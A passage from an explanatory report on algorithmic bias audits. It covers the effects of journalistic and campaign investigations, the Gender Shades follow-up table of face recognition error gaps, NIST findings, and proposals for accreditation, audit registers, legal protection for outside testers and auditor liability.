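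Journalists' investigations had the greatest effect. They contributed to a settlement in which the US Justice Department required Facebook to stop using a targeting tool for housing advertisements, and to the end of an algorithm for allocating liver transplants that favoured rich, urban patients. Campaign groups also won changes, such as a court order that stopped an algorithm from cutting support for people with developmental disabilities in Idaho. The effects of the consultancies' audits were mostly unclear.

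This comparison probably overstates how well journalists do, because Birhane and colleagues looked at two of the most prominent newsrooms, ProPublica and The Markup, and consultancies' successes may be confidential. But it is consistent with the earlier survey, in which 89 per cent of the auditors and other specialists agreed that companies do not act on ethical problems with AI unless they face public pressure.

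More recent research suggests that the field is still immature. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026) reviewed publications on auditing whole AI systems for bias and other risks. It counted more than 28 approaches, but over 66 per cent of the audits were concepts or proposals, and over half the publications did not specify the auditor's role. In aviation, by contrast, third-party auditors must train in a specific quality standard.

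### Do companies improve after a public audit?

The best evidence that audits can change companies' behaviour is Raji and Buolamwini's follow-up to Gender Shades. In December 2017 the Gender Shades researchers sent their findings to Microsoft, IBM and Face++, and in February 2018 they published them with the companies' names. Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 with the same portraits, which no company had received. They also tested Kairos and Amazon, which the first audit had not covered. The table shows the gap in error rates between the worst- and best-served groups, in percentage points.

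| Company | May 2017 | August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Face++ | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| IBM | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5 |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4 |

All three named companies had released new versions, and error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Error rates for lighter-skinned men had stayed the same or fallen slightly. Raji and Buolamwini suggest that naming several competitors at once pressured each to keep up.

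The study cannot prove that the audit caused the improvement. Nobody had tested Kairos and Amazon in 2017, so their products may have been improving as well, and the named companies may already have been working on new versions. But Amazon's later results support the view that public audits lead to improvement. Its gap on this task had almost disappeared by the time of the tests in *Saving Face*, after it too had faced a public audit.

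The improvement was also narrow. In 2019 NIST tested 189 face recognition algorithms on a different task, deciding whether two photographs show the same person. False matches were 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white ones, depending on the algorithm. And when IBM tried to collect more varied faces, it used photographs from the website Flickr without the consent of the people in them.

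### Proposals for stronger audits

Accreditation would make it harder for incompetent or lenient auditors to stay in business only if the accrediting body re-examined some of their audits and could withdraw their licences. Respondents to the 2022 survey ranked accreditation among the three least important of 13 possible regulations, and 95 per cent wanted the law to require audits. Some of them earn their living from audits, so they have a financial interest in both answers. Another risk is that industry will write the rules. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) describes a field driven largely by traditional audit firms, standards bodies, share prices and venture capital.

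Accreditation also leaves the company free to choose its auditor. A government could select auditors itself, which would prevent most opinion shopping. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes milder rules, under which auditors would disclose their financial ties, use standard contract terms and wait before moving between auditing and industry.

A public register would help most if it listed each audit as soon as the audit began. A company that hired three auditors and published one report would then have two entries with no published report. In the survey, 82 per cent of respondents supported compulsory disclosure, but split almost evenly between publishing everything and publishing only the main figures. A reasonable compromise would be to publish a summary and give the regulator the full report, as long as the summary included the number of people in each group and the number with missing data.

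Researchers and journalists would still need legal protection to test systems without a company's permission. One journalist told the survey team that the biggest barrier was the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, because automated data collection often breaks a website's terms of service. A federal court has ruled that research into algorithmic discrimination does not violate the act, but the journalist still saw the law as a threat because courts were divided. Hartmann and colleagues argue that the EU's audit system needs researchers and civil-society groups as well as hired auditors. Protecting this outside testing seems one of the most promising reforms, given how much journalists and campaign groups have achieved without special access.

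Liability could make auditors more careful, since a client's fee is less attractive if a rejected applicant can sue the auditor over a false assurance. Without agreed standards, however, a court would struggle to distinguish negligence from a reasonable difference of opinion. Liability can also discourage companies from testing. Several people interviewed for the 2022 survey said company lawyers preferred not to know about discrimination, because knowledge would create a duty to fix it. California's employment regulations weaken the incentive to avoid testing by allowing a lack of it to count against the employer in a discrimination case.
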